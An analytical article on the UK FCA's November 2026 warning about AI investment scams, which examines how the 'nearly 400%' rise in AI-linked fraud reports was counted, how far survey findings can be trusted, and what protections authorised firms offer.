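# The UK Financial Conduct Authority's November 2026 warning on AI investment scams

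## What the FCA said and who is involved

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) authorises financial firms in the UK and polices how people promote investments to the public. On 26 November 2026 it published a warning about investment scams that use artificial intelligence. Such scams are investment fraud, the crime of deceiving someone into paying for an investment that does not exist or is not what the seller described. The FCA (2026) said a third of UK adults had seen an investment promotion in the past year that they believed used AI.

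The trade magazine Actuarial Post carried the text of the release under the title *Check the firm before you invest as AI scams rise*. The FCA said that reports of investment fraud mentioning suspected use of AI rose by nearly 400% in a year, from 193 to 956. Victims of investment fraud of all kinds, not just the AI cases, lost an average of £28,188 in 2025/26. The release also included a survey, which found that most adults think they could spot an AI investment scam, but fewer are confident they could when the video shows somebody famous. The under-35s are the most confident, and they are much less likely than the over-65s to check that a firm is authorised.

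The figures of 193 and 956 come from Report Fraud, the national service that takes fraud reports for the police, and the police describe them more broadly than the FCA did. According to Report Fraud's *City of London Police intelligence assessment highlights emerging fraud trends*, they count reports in which the victim identified AI as a factor, and investment fraud is the largest group among them. Under either description, the reports record what victims suspected rather than forensic findings.

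Sheree Howard, the FCA's executive director of authorisations, gave the reason for the warning: "AI makes creating online scams easier and harder for people to identify." Howard runs the part of the FCA that decides which firms get permission to trade. She advised people to use Firm Checker, the FCA's public search tool, before taking up an investment, a pension opportunity, a loan or any other financial service. The tool shows whether a firm is authorised for the service on offer, gives contact details for the real firm, and lists firms that the FCA knows are operating without authorisation. People can use it to check a firm without having to judge whether a video is real.

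### What authorisation means

Authorisation is permission to carry on particular financial services in the UK. Most firms get it from the FCA, while banks and insurers get theirs from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which is part of the Bank of England. An applicant has to show, among other things, that it has enough money and suitable people in charge. Permission to arrange car loans does not allow a firm to manage someone's pension, so finding a firm's name in a search does not show that it is authorised for the service it is offering.

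The relevant law is the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. Section 19 forbids anyone to carry on a regulated financial activity in the UK without authorisation or an exemption. Section 21 forbids anyone acting in the course of business to issue an investment promotion (any advert, post, message or call that invites someone to invest) unless they are authorised or an authorised firm has approved the content. Breaking either rule is a crime, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. Section 21 also covers promotions from abroad that could have an effect in the UK, so a fraudster overseas who advertises to people in Leeds commits the offence too, though the authorities may be unable to arrest them.

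Promoting investments without permission is usually an offence, but there are exceptions. Some promotions to investment professionals and to certain wealthy investors are exempt, and someone who took all reasonable precautions has a defence. Some things that people buy as investments, like whisky casks or fine wine, mostly fall outside the FCA's remit. A missing authorisation therefore doesn't prove fraud. But a stranger with no permission of any kind who offers shares or (since October 2023) most cryptoassets to the general public is very probably breaking the law, even if the investment exists.

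This lets the FCA act early. *Investment scams surge*, by the consumer group Which?, gives an example. While Which? was investigating a firm called KnightPips, the FCA warned that the firm was acting without authorisation in the UK and told consumers to avoid it. The FCA did not have to show where anybody's money had gone. The KnightPips website went offline shortly after Which? asked the firm for comment. Online reviews would have been a less reliable guide, because KnightPips had routinely flagged its negative reviews to Trustpilot, which removed many of them.

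### What an authorised firm offers

Authorisation also affects where customers can turn when something goes wrong. They can turn first to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial businesses and can require a business to pay. From 1 April 2026 it can award up to £455,000 for complaints about things a firm did, or failed to do, on or after 1 April 2019. For anything earlier the limit is £205,000.

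The other is the Financial Services Compensation Scheme (FSCS), which compensates customers of firms that have gone out of business. The Bank of England's *What is the FSCS and what is the new deposit protection limit?* explains that the scheme typically becomes involved when a firm enters an insolvency process such as administration or liquidation. FSCS's *Investments* gives the limit as £85,000 per eligible person, per firm, for an investment provider or adviser that failed after 1 April 2019. The limit for deposits is higher, now £120,000.

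These protections are limited. Neither body covers a loss simply because the market fell, and the FSCS generally has no role while a firm can still pay its debts. Someone with £200,000 in a failed investment firm could still lose £115,000. Even these limited protections are generally unavailable to customers of an unauthorised operation. The same is true for victims of a clone firm, a fraudulent operation that uses the name and details of a genuine authorised firm, because the genuine firm never dealt with them. Their remaining option is a possible claim against the bank that sent the payment, under separate rules.

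Many people seem not to know the limits of regulatory protection. International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says* reported on earlier FCA research into 18- to 40-year-olds who invest or are considering it. Of these, 32% thought they would get compensation from the FSCS or the Ombudsman if acting on an AI tool's advice went badly, and 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated. The FCA said that general-purpose chatbots are not regulated, although a tool set up specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within its remit. The research was about people asking AI for help, not about fraud, but the mistake is related because they assume an official body backs what they see on the screen.

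### An ordinary investment fraud, without AI

Investment fraud was effective before anyone could fake a video. Suppose a woman with £30,000 in savings sees a Facebook advert for a cryptocurrency trading service. She leaves her number, and a man calling himself her account manager rings the same afternoon. He is patient and friendly and asks for only £250 to start. She gets a login to a trading platform, and two weeks later it shows a balance of £410.

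No trade has taken place. Her £250 went straight to the fraudsters, and the £410 is just a number they put on a web page. But she has no reason to know that, and a service that turns £250 into £410 in a fortnight looks like a good place for the rest of her savings. She sends £5,000 and then £20,000. When she asks to take some of it out, the account manager tells her she must first pay a tax bill or a release fee. She pays it, and he stops answering the phone.

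The sums here are invented, but the sequence is standard. Resolver's *Investment scams are becoming more sophisticated* describes the same sequence on fake cryptocurrency platforms: victims see apparent profits, are encouraged to invest more, and discover the fraud only when they try to withdraw. They discover it that late because fraudsters can display false profits for free but need real money to pay a withdrawal. Some fraudsters pay out a small early withdrawal to secure a much larger deposit.

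Two American cases from autumn 2026 show how large these scams can get. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, alleges that one scheme took $37.4 million from 1,500 investors, an average of about $25,000 each. IBTimes UK's *1,500 Investors Allegedly Duped Into Selling 401(k)s and Homes* (2026) describes the scheme as using fake advisers, documents and trading platforms, and none of these requires AI.

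In the other case, AI was the sales pitch. Romero (2026), in *Fake signals, frozen accounts*, reported the SEC's allegation that two shell entities impersonated advisers at the financial firms Raymond James and Citadel Securities, drew more than 300 investors through WhatsApp group chats onto a fake crypto platform, and misappropriated $12.5 million. They allegedly sold the platform as AI trading, but the AI trading signals did not exist. The FCA's survey finding instead concerns promotions that people believe were made with AI. "AI investment scam" is a natural name for both, and a victim of either could honestly mention AI when reporting it.

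In a slower version, usually called "pig butchering", the fraudster spends a long time building a relationship with the victim, often a romantic one, before mentioning any investment. The FCA said in a 2025 notice about scammers who impersonate it that, once the victim has lost money, the scammers can come back posing as the FCA and offer to help recover it. Steve Smart, the FCA's joint executive director of enforcement and market oversight, said the regulator never asks people to transfer money to it.

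### Deepfakes and voice clones

A deepfake is a video, image or audio clip generated or altered with AI to show a real person saying or doing something they did not. In investment fraud, it is commonly a video of a trusted public figure seeming to recommend a scheme.

A voice clone is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person. A fraudster gives software a recording of that person talking and can then make the clone read any script.

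Using a deepfake changes the advert in the story above, but little else. The police summary includes a victim who invested after seeing what looked like a well-known celebrity promoting an opportunity on social media. As in the version without AI, the victim then saw apparent profits on a platform and was encouraged to invest more. The victim only later found warnings suggesting that the video was AI-generated and linked to a scam.

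People in the FCA's survey named Martin Lewis, the consumer finance journalist who founded the website MoneySavingExpert, more often than any other public figure. He is an obvious choice for fraudsters because his reputation rests on telling people what to do with their money. In 2018 he sued Facebook over scam adverts that used his name and photograph. At that time, scammers needed only a still picture and an invented quotation. By July 2026 the fakes were AI-generated, and *'I'm Losing This Battle'* (Puri, 2026) reported his call for stronger online safety measures and better protection against fraudulent adverts.

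### Who runs Report Fraud

The City of London Police, a small force that leads the country's police on fraud, runs Report Fraud. The service replaced Action Fraud on 4 December 2025, and City of London Police's *Report Fraud launches* (2026) announced the full public launch on 20 January 2026.

Report Fraud (2025) takes reports from England, Wales and Northern Ireland, while people in Scotland call Police Scotland on 101. The FCA's warning therefore put together figures for different areas, one set from a survey of adults across the UK and the other from a count of reports that excludes Scotland.

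Report Fraud's name may also lead people to expect more than the service does. A victim reports online or by phone and gets a police crime reference number. An analysis team assesses the report and sends it to the appropriate organisation, which may be a local police force. Report Fraud does not investigate cases itself and cannot tell a victim how a case is progressing. It does provide specialist support, which the police say more than 10,600 victims received between January and June 2026.

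### How the press reported the warning

The financial trade publication Investment Week and its sister title, Professional Adviser, covered the release the same morning. Both ran Jack Roach's *FCA sounds alarm as AI investment scams rise nearly 400%* (2026), which led with the percentage.

The FCA wrote about reports that mention suspected AI, but Professional Adviser's opening line said that "scams involving AI" had risen by almost 400%. That is a stronger claim, because reports can also rise when more victims think to mention AI. The article then put the £28,188 average loss in the same sentence as the 956 reports, so a hurried reader could easily mistake it for the average loss to an AI scam.

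It also credited the counts to the FCA's own research, but the police had published both in September, along with the 395% increase, in their first annual assessment of reports to the service. The FCA's additions in November were the survey and the advice to check the firm, and the headline mentioned neither.

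## How the "nearly 400%" figure was counted

The percentage comes from two numbers in the City of London Police's *Report Fraud Annual Assessment*, which the force published on 3 September 2026, twelve weeks before the FCA's warning. The national reporting service received 193 AI-linked reports, meaning ones in which the victim brought up AI, in the financial year 2024/25 and 956 in 2025/26. The difference is 763 reports, and dividing it by the earlier year's count gives the increase:

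(956 − 193) / 193 = 3.95, or 395%

A 395% increase means almost five times as many reports, not four, because the 763 additional reports come on top of the original 193. Chance alone might move a yearly count of about 193 by thirty or forty, so it can't explain a rise of this size.

But 193 is a low starting point, and it takes only 193 more reports to add 100 percentage points to the increase. The service went from about one AI-linked report every two days to between two and three a day, from an area with more than 60 million people.

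### All fraud, or only investment fraud?

In the release that Actuarial Post carried, the FCA treats all 956 reports as investment fraud, while the police say only that investment fraud made up the largest proportion. The police's own examples suggest that some of the reports were about other kinds of fraud. Report Fraud mentions victims who believed that criminals had cloned a voice to get past a bank's telephone security, which is theft from an account and involves no investment offer.

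The "largest proportion" of reports may be far less than half, as American data show. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers complaints to the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), the rough US equivalent of Report Fraud. The centre received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that referred to AI. Investment fraud was the largest type, with 4,356 complaints, just under a fifth of the total. Extortion came next with 1,764, then personal data breaches with 1,204, and there were hundreds of complaints each about harassment, fake jobs and romance scams. The FBI's table gives a crime type for only about 13,500 of the AI-linked complaints, and investment fraud makes up about a third of those.

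If the British reports split the same way, roughly 190 to 310 of the 956 would be about investments. Nobody has shown that they do, and the share may well be higher, since the police say victims commonly described AI-generated videos of public figures endorsing investments.

The two organisations give identical numbers, so one of them has probably mislabelled the other's count. More likely, the FCA took a police total for all fraud and described it too narrowly, since the police collected the reports and had the details. But neither the police summary nor the FCA's release breaks the total down by fraud type, and the discrepancy is unresolved. It is safe to say that AI-linked fraud reports rose by 395%, and that investment fraud was the largest group among them in 2025/26.

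Neither release explains how the police identified the reports they counted, either. The reporting form could ask victims whether the fraudster used AI, or analysts could search victims' written accounts for words like "deepfake". A direct question would prompt victims to mention suspicions they might otherwise have left out. A word search would miss a victim who wrote only "the video was fake", and it could pick up one who wrote about an "AI trading bot". Switching methods between the two years would change the count even if fraudsters did nothing new.

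Either way, the victim made the judgement. The police acknowledge this when they give the count, but in the next sentence, about losses, they call the same cases "AI-enabled crime".

### How large the problem is in reports and in money

Losses in the AI-linked reports rose eightfold, from £1.2 million to £9.6 million, while the number of reports rose fivefold. The average loss per report therefore rose from about £6,200 to about £10,000. That increase may not mean much, because a few large losses can move an average over so few reports. A single £500,000 loss would add more than £500 to the average across all 956 reports.

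If each of the 956 victims had lost £28,188, the FCA's average for all investment fraud, the total would have been about £26.9 million, nearly three times what the police recorded.

The £10,000 average doesn't show whether AI makes an investment scam more or less costly, because the FCA and the police describe the 956 reports differently. If the FCA is right that all of them concern investments, AI investment scams take less from each victim than ordinary ones, since £10,000 is a bit over a third of £28,188. If the police description is right, the count also includes frauds that cost their victims little or nothing, which lower the average. In the FBI's figures, investment fraud makes up a fifth of AI-linked complaints but 71% of the money. Applying those proportions to the British totals, only as an illustration, gives an average of between £25,000 and £36,000 for the investment cases, depending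 on whether one includes the complaints with no listed type. That is about what investment fraud costs its victims anyway. In the American data, AI-linked investment complaints involved larger losses, at about $145,000 each against $118,500 for all investment complaints.

AI-linked reports are also a small part of all investment fraud. The City of London Police's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* (2026) gives 34,673 reports of investment fraud in the calendar year, up 31% on 2024, with losses of £879.8 million and an average of £25,612 per person. The 956 AI-linked reports equal 2.8% of those reports, and their £9.6 million in losses equals 1.1% of the money lost. If some of the 956 had nothing to do with investments, the true shares are lower.

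Calendar 2025 and the financial year 2025/26 overlap only from April to December. The 3% would be badly wrong only if investment fraud reports had collapsed in early 2026, and there is no sign that they did. The average loss for 2025/26 was 10% higher than for calendar 2025.

So about 97 in every 100 people who reported an investment fraud did not mention AI. Some may have been targeted with AI without noticing, but AI-linked cases are still a small minority of those reported to the police.

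### What could have moved the count

The count includes a fraud only if the victim reports it and mentions AI. The number of AI-linked reports can therefore rise because victims report more frauds or because a larger share of their reports mention AI.

General growth in investment fraud explains very little of the 395% rise. Reports of investment fraud rose by 31% in 2025. If AI-linked reports had grown at the same rate, they would have gone from 193 to about 253, which accounts for 60 of the extra 763. To produce the rest, the share of reports mentioning AI must have risen nearly fourfold (4.95 ÷ 1.31 = 3.8), from about 0.7% to 2.8%. This calculation is rough because it treats all AI-linked reports as investment fraud and mixes calendar with financial years.

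That share may have risen fourfold because fraudsters used AI in more of their scams, because victims became more likely to notice, suspect and mention it, or both. The published counts fit three cases equally well. AI use may have risen almost fourfold while victims were no more likely to mention it, both may have about doubled, or AI use may not have grown and victims mentioning it more often accounted for the whole increase. Only evidence from elsewhere can help distinguish these cases.

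#### More use of AI

The best outside evidence that criminals used AI more comes from a fraud assessment by the National Assessment Centre (2026), which produces intelligence assessments for the UK's National Crime Agency. The centre wrote it to inform the government's 2026 Fraud Strategy, and found that criminals, including organised crime groups, were increasingly using generative AI. It also judged that the fraud threat to people and businesses was "likely" to have grown between 2023 and 2025, which in British intelligence writing conventionally means a probability of about 55% to 75%.

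It is useful here because it draws on intelligence and open sources rather than simply repeating what victims told the police. The City of London Police said something similar in April 2026, that fraudsters were making more use of AI-generated videos and deepfake endorsements, but it relied on victims' reports, so its statement can't count as separate confirmation. Neither organisation put a number on the increase, so their statements would fit either a doubling of AI use or a tenfold rise.

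#### More awareness of AI

Nobody seems to have measured how much of the rise comes from victims knowing more about AI, but romance fraud offers a useful parallel. According to FStech's *Romance fraud victims lost over £102m last year* (2026), the police received 10,784 reports of romance fraud in 2025, up 29%, and attributed part of the increase to growing awareness and confidence among victims. If awareness could raise the count for an old crime that most people have heard of, it could surely raise one that depends on victims recognising a new technology and knowing what to call it.

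Awareness and use probably rise together. When more fake celebrity videos circulate, more people see them, more newspapers write about them, and victims are quicker to suspect one. That makes it hard to say how much of the 763 is due to each cause, even with much better data.

#### The change of reporting service

Report Fraud replaced Action Fraud partway through 2025/26, so the police drew the first year's count entirely from the old service and the second year's from roughly eight months of the old service and four of the new. Report Fraud (2026) insists in a presentation that it is a new service, not a rebrand, and that it takes all reports of fraud and cyber crime. RegTech Analyst's *City of London Police unveils new Report Fraud gateway* describes a service designed to make reporting quicker and clearer. The City of London Police commissioner, Pete O'Doherty, acknowledged that victims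 too often felt unsure where to turn. A service that is easier to use should attract more reports of every type of crime it covers.

The new service could explain the whole increase only if it took more than 200 AI-linked reports a month, about thirteen times the 2024/25 rate of about 16. At that earlier rate, the old service would have taken about 129 reports in the first eight months of 2025/26, leaving 827 for the last four. A friendlier website would not cause a rise that large, but a new question about AI on the form might, if there is one. Monthly counts would largely settle this, since a sudden jump in December 2025 would suggest the form was the cause, while a steady climb through the year would suggest something else.

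The new service also can't have caused most of the 31% rise in investment fraud reports. Those reports began to climb in March 2025 and peaked in July and September, before the service existed.

#### When victims find out

Reports also arrive late. The City of London Police said that the rise in investment fraud reports partly reflected when victims realise they have been deceived, and that reports peaked in the summer and September, when many people review their investments. A woman who paid a fraudster in February 2025 and tried to withdraw her money in June is counted in 2025/26, even though the fraud began in 2024/25. Some of the growth in one year's reports may therefore reflect fraud from the year before, but this delay seems unlikely to have produced a fivefold increase.

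#### Frauds in which AI was the product

Some fraudsters advertise AI products but don't necessarily use AI themselves, like the operators of the fake AI trading platform in the American case described earlier. Whether their victims count as AI-linked depends on the definition. The FBI marks a complaint as AI-related if it mentions AI at all, so a complaint about a nonexistent AI trading robot would qualify.

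The British definition, which requires only that AI be "a factor", is vaguer and could include the same buyer. Police describe a typical case as involving a celebrity in an AI-generated video, which suggests that these product cases do not make up most of the 956. But no British count of them has been published, so this explanation remains possible but unproven.

#### Victims who never notice

The factors described so far would raise the count or make it less clear, but victims who don't realise that a fraudster used AI would lower it, and there may be many of them. EC1 Echo's *Londoners disproportionately targeted by online fraudsters* reports that officials at a London Assembly committee said AI keeps scammers one step ahead of public awareness. If the fakes are improving quickly, AI-linked reports could even fall while AI fraud increases.

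Complaints of investment fraud that mentioned AI accounted for $632 million in losses in 2025, while losses to investment fraud of all kinds exceeded $8 billion. The FBI says the gap demonstrates that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. It doesn't, because the gap would look the same if most of the fraudsters hadn't used AI. The FBI may well be right about victims, but it needs other evidence, such as an examination of the adverts and recordings from a sample of cases in which nobody mentioned AI.

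If a victim's report doesn't mention AI, that is only weak evidence that none was used. More than a quarter of the British investment fraud victims didn't give their location, which they presumably knew, and it is much harder for a victim to tell whether a caller used software to write his script. Victims can also report AI when none was used, because someone who has read about deepfakes may blame one when a fraudster simply edited a genuine clip.

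A real increase in criminals' use of AI is very probably part of the explanation, and greater awareness is probably another part. The evidence doesn't show that AI fraud itself grew by 395%, or by any other particular amount.

### Frauds that nobody reports

The police count also leaves out everyone who never contacts them. The Crime Survey for England and Wales asks a sample of the public what happened to them, whether or not they told anyone. It estimated 4.1 million incidents of fraud in 2024, according to the Report Fraud presentation, and four million in the year to September 2025, according to EC1 Echo. These estimates cover every type of fraud, including many small card thefts, so they can't be used as the total from which the 956 came. They do show that overall fraud stayed roughly level while reports of investment fraud were rising fast.

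The most detailed recent evidence on who reports scams and why is American. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) surveyed 5,173 adults in January and February 2026, and 472 said they or someone in their household had lost money to a scam in 2025. Most of these victims (79%) had told somebody, usually a bank. But only 13% of the scams were reported to federal law enforcement or the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and 18% were reported to state or local police.

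People were more likely to report when they had lost more. They reported 3% of losses under $125 to federal authorities, 11% of losses from $125 to $1,999, and 20% of losses of $2,000 or more. Among those who had told nobody, 75% thought reporting wouldn't get the money back, 64% didn't think it would stop future scams, and 58% said they didn't know where to report.

Britain has a single national reporting service for most of the country, so its reporting rates may be better. But the pattern is probably similar, which would mean that police figures overrepresent large losses. The median loss in Gallup's survey was $500, while the British police averages for investment fraud are above £25,000. Much of that difference comes from the type of fraud, but some may come from people not bothering to report a £300 loss. An AI-generated advert that took £200 from each of a thousand people might barely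 appear in the police count.

Gallup estimated that Americans lost $68 billion to scams in 2025, more than four times the $16 billion reported to the Federal Trade Commission. The estimate is rough because it relies on an average loss that a few large cases dominate. Gallup gives a range of $33 billion to $114 billion, and even the low end is about double the reported figure.

Under-reporting makes the level of fraud look too low, but it distorts the growth rate only if the share of victims who report changes between the two years. If one in ten victims reported in each year, 193 reports would represent 1,930 frauds and 956 would represent 9,560, which is still an increase of 395%. That share may well have changed when the service changed partway through the second year.

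### How other measures compare

UK Finance (2026), the trade body for British banks and payment firms, separately collects data from its members on authorised push payment fraud, in which the fraudster tricks the victim into sending the payment. It put investment scam losses at £221.5 million in 2025, up 40%. Cases rose by 26% to 14,893 (Financial Planning Today, *Crooks steal £1.3bn through payment fraud*, 2026). The table shows these figures beside the others.

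| Source | What it counts | Period | Result | Where AI comes in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report Fraud | Victims' reports of fraud, in England, Wales and Northern Ireland | 2025/26 | 956 reports, £9.6m | The victim identified AI as a factor |
| City of London Police | Victims' reports of investment fraud | Calendar 2025 | 34,673 reports, £879.8m | Counts cases with and without AI |
| UK Finance | Investment scams in which a member firm's customer sent the payment | Calendar 2025 | 14,893 cases, £221.5m | Counts cases with and without AI |
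| FBI | Complaints of investment fraud to IC3 | Calendar 2025 | 4,356 complaints, $632m | The complaint refers to AI in any way |
| Gallup | Scams of all kinds that cost a US household money | Calendar 2025 | 12% of scams | The respondent said the scam included AI or a deepfake |

The banks put investment fraud losses at £221.5 million, a quarter of the police figure of £879.8 million, and their case count is 43% of the police count. Both can be right, because UK Finance counts payments that customers of its member firms authorised themselves, while the police record whatever victims say they lost, by any route. Money moved out of a cryptocurrency wallet, for example, might appear only in the police total. A victim who reported to both the bank and the police appears in both totals, so adding them would count some money twice.

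The comparison is still useful because police reports of investment fraud and the banks' cases rose by similar amounts, 31% and 26%. The banks collect their figures differently, without relying on anyone using the police website. The evidence for a rise of between a quarter and a third in recorded investment fraud is therefore much firmer than the evidence for the 395% figure, but it doesn't show how much of that fraud involved AI.

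The American shares are higher than the British ones. AI-linked complaints made up 6% of the FBI's investment fraud complaints and 7% of the losses, against no more than about 3% and 1% in Britain. American fraudsters may use AI more, or American victims may be quicker to mention it. The FBI's definition may also raise the American shares, since it covers any reference to AI. There is no American growth rate to compare with the 395%. In its tables on victims aged 60 and over, the FBI notes that it didn't record AI as a category in 2023 or 2024.

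Gallup's 12% is the highest share and the least comparable. It covers every kind of scam, and only 19% of the scams in the survey involved an investment opportunity. Many were things like online purchases that never arrived. It also counts every scam equally, whether the loss was $50 or $50,000, whereas the FBI's 7% is a share of the money lost. Finally, Gallup asked each respondent directly whether the scam included AI or a deepfake, and people will say yes to that question more often than they will mention AI unprompted in a complaint.

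The survey's sample of victims is also small. Twelve per cent of 472 households is about 57, and Gallup gives a margin of error of 5.2 percentage points for this group, so the real share could be as low as 7% or as high as 17%. Each household described only its most costly scam of the year. Gallup cautions that victims may find it hard to detect the use of AI.

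## What the survey of UK adults measured

Gallup's AI figure came from people whose households had lost money. The FCA surveyed UK adults in general, most of whom have never lost money to an investment fraud, and asked what they believed they had seen and what they thought they would do. Actuarial Post carried these results from the release:

| What respondents said | All adults | Under-35s | Over-65s |
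|---|---|---|---|
| They saw an investment promotion in the past year that they believe used AI | 33% | 56% | – |
| They could identify an investment scam that used AI | 62% | 74% | – |
| They could tell whether AI had generated or altered a recording of a well-known person | 49% | – | – |
| They would check whether a firm is FCA-authorised before investing | – | 38% | 73% |

A dash marks a figure that the release doesn't give. The FCA calls under-35s "the most confident and the most exposed" without giving older people's answers to the same two questions, but the overall figures allow a rough estimate. Under-35s make up about 27% of UK adults. If 56% of them believe they have seen an AI promotion, and 33% of all adults do, the rate among people aged 35 and over must be about 25%. By the same method, about 58% of the older group think they could spot a scam. The two groups therefore differ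 by about 31 points on whether they think they have seen an AI promotion, but by only about 16 on whether they think they could spot a scam.

A third of UK adults is nearly 18 million people. Someone who saw one suspicious video among 200 ordinary adverts counts the same as someone who saw only fakes, so the figure doesn't measure the share of investment promotions that use AI.

The release also gives no earlier survey for comparison, so the survey can't show that AI promotions have become more common. The "rise" in the FCA's headline depends entirely on the police count.

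### Who answered, and what the FCA asked them

The release text omits the polling company's name, the number of respondents, the interview dates and the exact questions. Investment Week tagged its article on the warning with Kantar, a market research company. Kantar may well have run the survey, but a topic tag is weak evidence.

The missing sample size probably matters least. With 1,000 respondents, the sampling error on the 33% would be about three points either way. Even if the FCA had reached only 100 people under 35 and 100 over 65, the margin of error on the 35-point gap in who would check a firm would be about 13 points, so chance couldn't explain the gap.

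How the pollster found people matters more, and the FCA has used quite different methods in other surveys. For Financial Lives, its large survey of consumers and their finances, the FCA picks addresses at random and sends invitations by post, so people who would never sign up for surveys can still be selected. For an April 2026 study of how consumers use and view AI, the FCA questioned 5,026 people from an online panel, Yonder Live, with quotas to make them match the population.

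Quotas can give an online panel the right number of 70-year-olds, but they will all be people who choose to answer surveys online. They probably see more online adverts than other people their age, and they may be quicker to suspect that an advert uses AI. If the November survey used a panel like this, the 33% could be somewhat too high, and the over-65s' answers would represent their age group less accurately than younger people's answers represent theirs.

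The question's wording could also change the results. The release describes the promotions in one place as ones that people believe "used" AI and in another as "AI-generated", presumably for the same question. These differ, because an advert for an app that claims to trade with AI could count as using AI even if a person wrote and filmed all of it. Some of the 33% may have had adverts like that in mind, but we would need to see the questionnaire to know whether the wording allowed it.

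### Confidence and good intentions

The 62% figure measures people's confidence rather than their skill. Measuring skill requires an experiment in which people judge real and fake material, and the release does not report one.

The FCA compares the 62% with the 49% and concludes that people are less confident when a well-known person is involved. That may be true, but the two questions also covered different tasks. One was about identifying a scam, and the other was about judging whether AI made or altered a recording. Someone who sees a famous investor promise to double their money in a month can reject the offer without knowing whether the video is real. To isolate the effect of fame, the FCA would have had to ask the same question about a recording of a stranger.

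If the same people answered both questions, the 13-point difference means that at least 13% of adults think they could identify an AI scam but didn't say they could tell a fake recording of a celebrity from a real one. Some of them may sensibly be relying on other warning signs, while others may not have thought about what a scam with a convincing fake would look like.

The question about checking firms was about intentions, and people tend to give surveys answers that make them look careful. When the FCA launched Firm Checker, it reported that 60% of consumers said they always or usually verify emails, messages or calls before giving out personal or financial information, but nobody observed whether they did. The shares who said they would check a firm's authorisation, 73% of over-65s and 38% of under-35s, may likewise be too high.

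The age gap could also partly reflect how the FCA asked the question. If respondents chose from a list of things they might do before investing, a 25-year-old might have ticked "read online reviews" or "ask a friend" and left authorisation out. A direct yes-or-no question would probably have produced higher figures. But neither format alone seems likely to create a 35-point gap. This is probably the survey's most useful finding for the FCA, because people can check authorisation without judging a video.

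The finding that 62% of under-35s didn't say they would check the firm is more worrying because 74% of that age group think they could identify an AI scam. The two figures add up to 136%, so if all under-35s answered both questions, at least 36% must be in both groups, and the overlap could be as high as 62%. People in both groups would rely on their own judgement instead of using the check that the FCA recommends.

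### Believed exposure and actual exposure

The 33% figure counts people who *believe* they saw an AI promotion. Like the victims who report to the police, they can fail to spot a fake or wrongly suspect an ordinary advert. SAN's *Can law enforcement catch up to AI scams?* reports the FBI's view that AI-made content is getting harder to detect.

These errors can make the survey result very different from the true rate. As an invented example, suppose 600 of every 1,000 adults saw an AI-made investment promotion in the past year. The fakes were convincing, so only 45% of those 600 (270 people) noticed one. Of the other 400, 15% (60 people) wrongly thought an ordinary advert was AI-made. In the survey, 330 people, or 33%, would say they had seen an AI promotion, when the true figure is 60%.

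Now suppose that only 200 of the 1,000 saw one, and 85% of them, or 170 people, noticed. If 20% of the remaining 800 wrongly suspected an ordinary advert, that would add 160. The survey would again find 330, but the true figure would be 20%, and nearly half of the people who said yes would be wrong.

As a formula, if *p* is the share of adults who really saw an AI promotion, *s* the share of those people who noticed, and *f* the share of everyone else who wrongly think they saw one, then:

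believed exposure = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

The survey measures only the left-hand side of the equation. Experiments can give some idea of *s* and *f*, but people who know they are in a test look more carefully than people scrolling through Facebook. A better way to measure *p* would be to record the adverts that a sample of people receive and then investigate how the advertisers made them. That would be slow and expensive, and some advertisers would be hard to trace.

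Even then, researchers would have to decide what counts as using AI. If it includes a building society generating a picture or tidying up its wording with a chatbot, the true rate is probably well above a third, since nobody can reliably tell that a chatbot wrote a sentence. If only deepfakes of real people count, the rate could be lower.

The building society example also shows why the 33% isn't a count of people who saw scams. A respondent can correctly say that an advert used AI even if it came from an authorised firm offering a real product. Readers could easily assume otherwise because the release puts the figure in a warning about fraud.

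The finding about Martin Lewis has a similar weakness. The release omits how many people named him and how large his lead was. Fraudsters may well use his face more than any other, but people are also likely to remember a face they know, and his long public campaign against scam adverts has taught many of them to suspect any advert he appears in. A fake of a less famous fund manager could circulate just as widely, yet few survey respondents might mention it.

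### Are under-35s "the most exposed"?

Under-35s are more than twice as likely as older adults to believe they have seen an AI promotion, 56% against roughly 25%. The FCA takes this to mean they are more exposed. They may also be better at noticing AI or quicker to suspect it, and either would raise their figure even if they saw no more AI promotions than older adults.

In an extreme case, the two age groups could have exactly the same exposure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60% of each group saw an AI promotion. If 80% of the young people who saw one noticed, and 20% of those who didn't see one wrongly thought they had, the survey result for young people would be 56%. If those rates were 35% and 10% for the older group, its result would be 25%. Both results match the survey's actual figures.

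That case is unlikely, and some of the gap is probably real, because younger people generally spend more time on social media, where many of these promotions appear. But the survey also found that under-35s are more confident that they can spot AI scams, which is a reason to think the gap in exposure is smaller than the gap in belief. If their confidence is justified, they notice more of the AI promotions they see, and if it isn't, they probably label more ordinary adverts as AI. Either would push up the 56%.

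"Exposed" can also mean at risk of losing money, but none of the survey results in the release concern losses. The Financial Lives survey came closer to measuring this. Of its 17,950 participants, 1.5% reported experiencing a fraud or scam involving pensions or investments in the 12 months to May 2024. The FCA scaled this up to about 800,000 people across the UK.

In November 2026, thinking one had seen an AI promotion was therefore about 22 times as common as experiencing pension or investment fraud of any kind had been in 2024. The surveys are more than two years apart and asked about different things, so the ratio is only a rough guide. But most people who think they have seen an AI promotion evidently don't become victims, and the group that sees the most adverts need not lose the most. A 70-year-old with a pension pot who sees one convincing fake, for example, may be in more danger than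 a student who sees many.

### Trust in AI tools: the August survey

The FCA published two other surveys in the months before the warning, both about younger people and investing. They give some idea of how this age group decides what to trust, but neither measured exposure to AI scams.

The FCA surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 on 24 July 2026 through Attest, an online research platform, and reported the results in August in *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*. All respondents either owned investments or would consider buying some in the next 12 months. 56% trusted AI tools, compared with 47% for TV and radio, 46% for the press and 29% for social media influencers. About two-thirds expected to rely on AI more over the next year.

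Many respondents misunderstood their legal protection, but they were better informed about AI's accuracy. 73% knew that AI can give wrong information, and 86% knew they should check the sources it cites. Yet 38% thought it was fine to make an investment decision based solely on an AI's answer. Since 86% and 38% add up to 124%, at least 24% of respondents agreed with both statements. Perhaps they saw checking the sources as part of using AI, or perhaps they agreed with two reasonable-sounding statements without comparing them. Attitude surveys often produce answers like these, which is another reason to treat the 62% and 74% confidence figures from November with caution.

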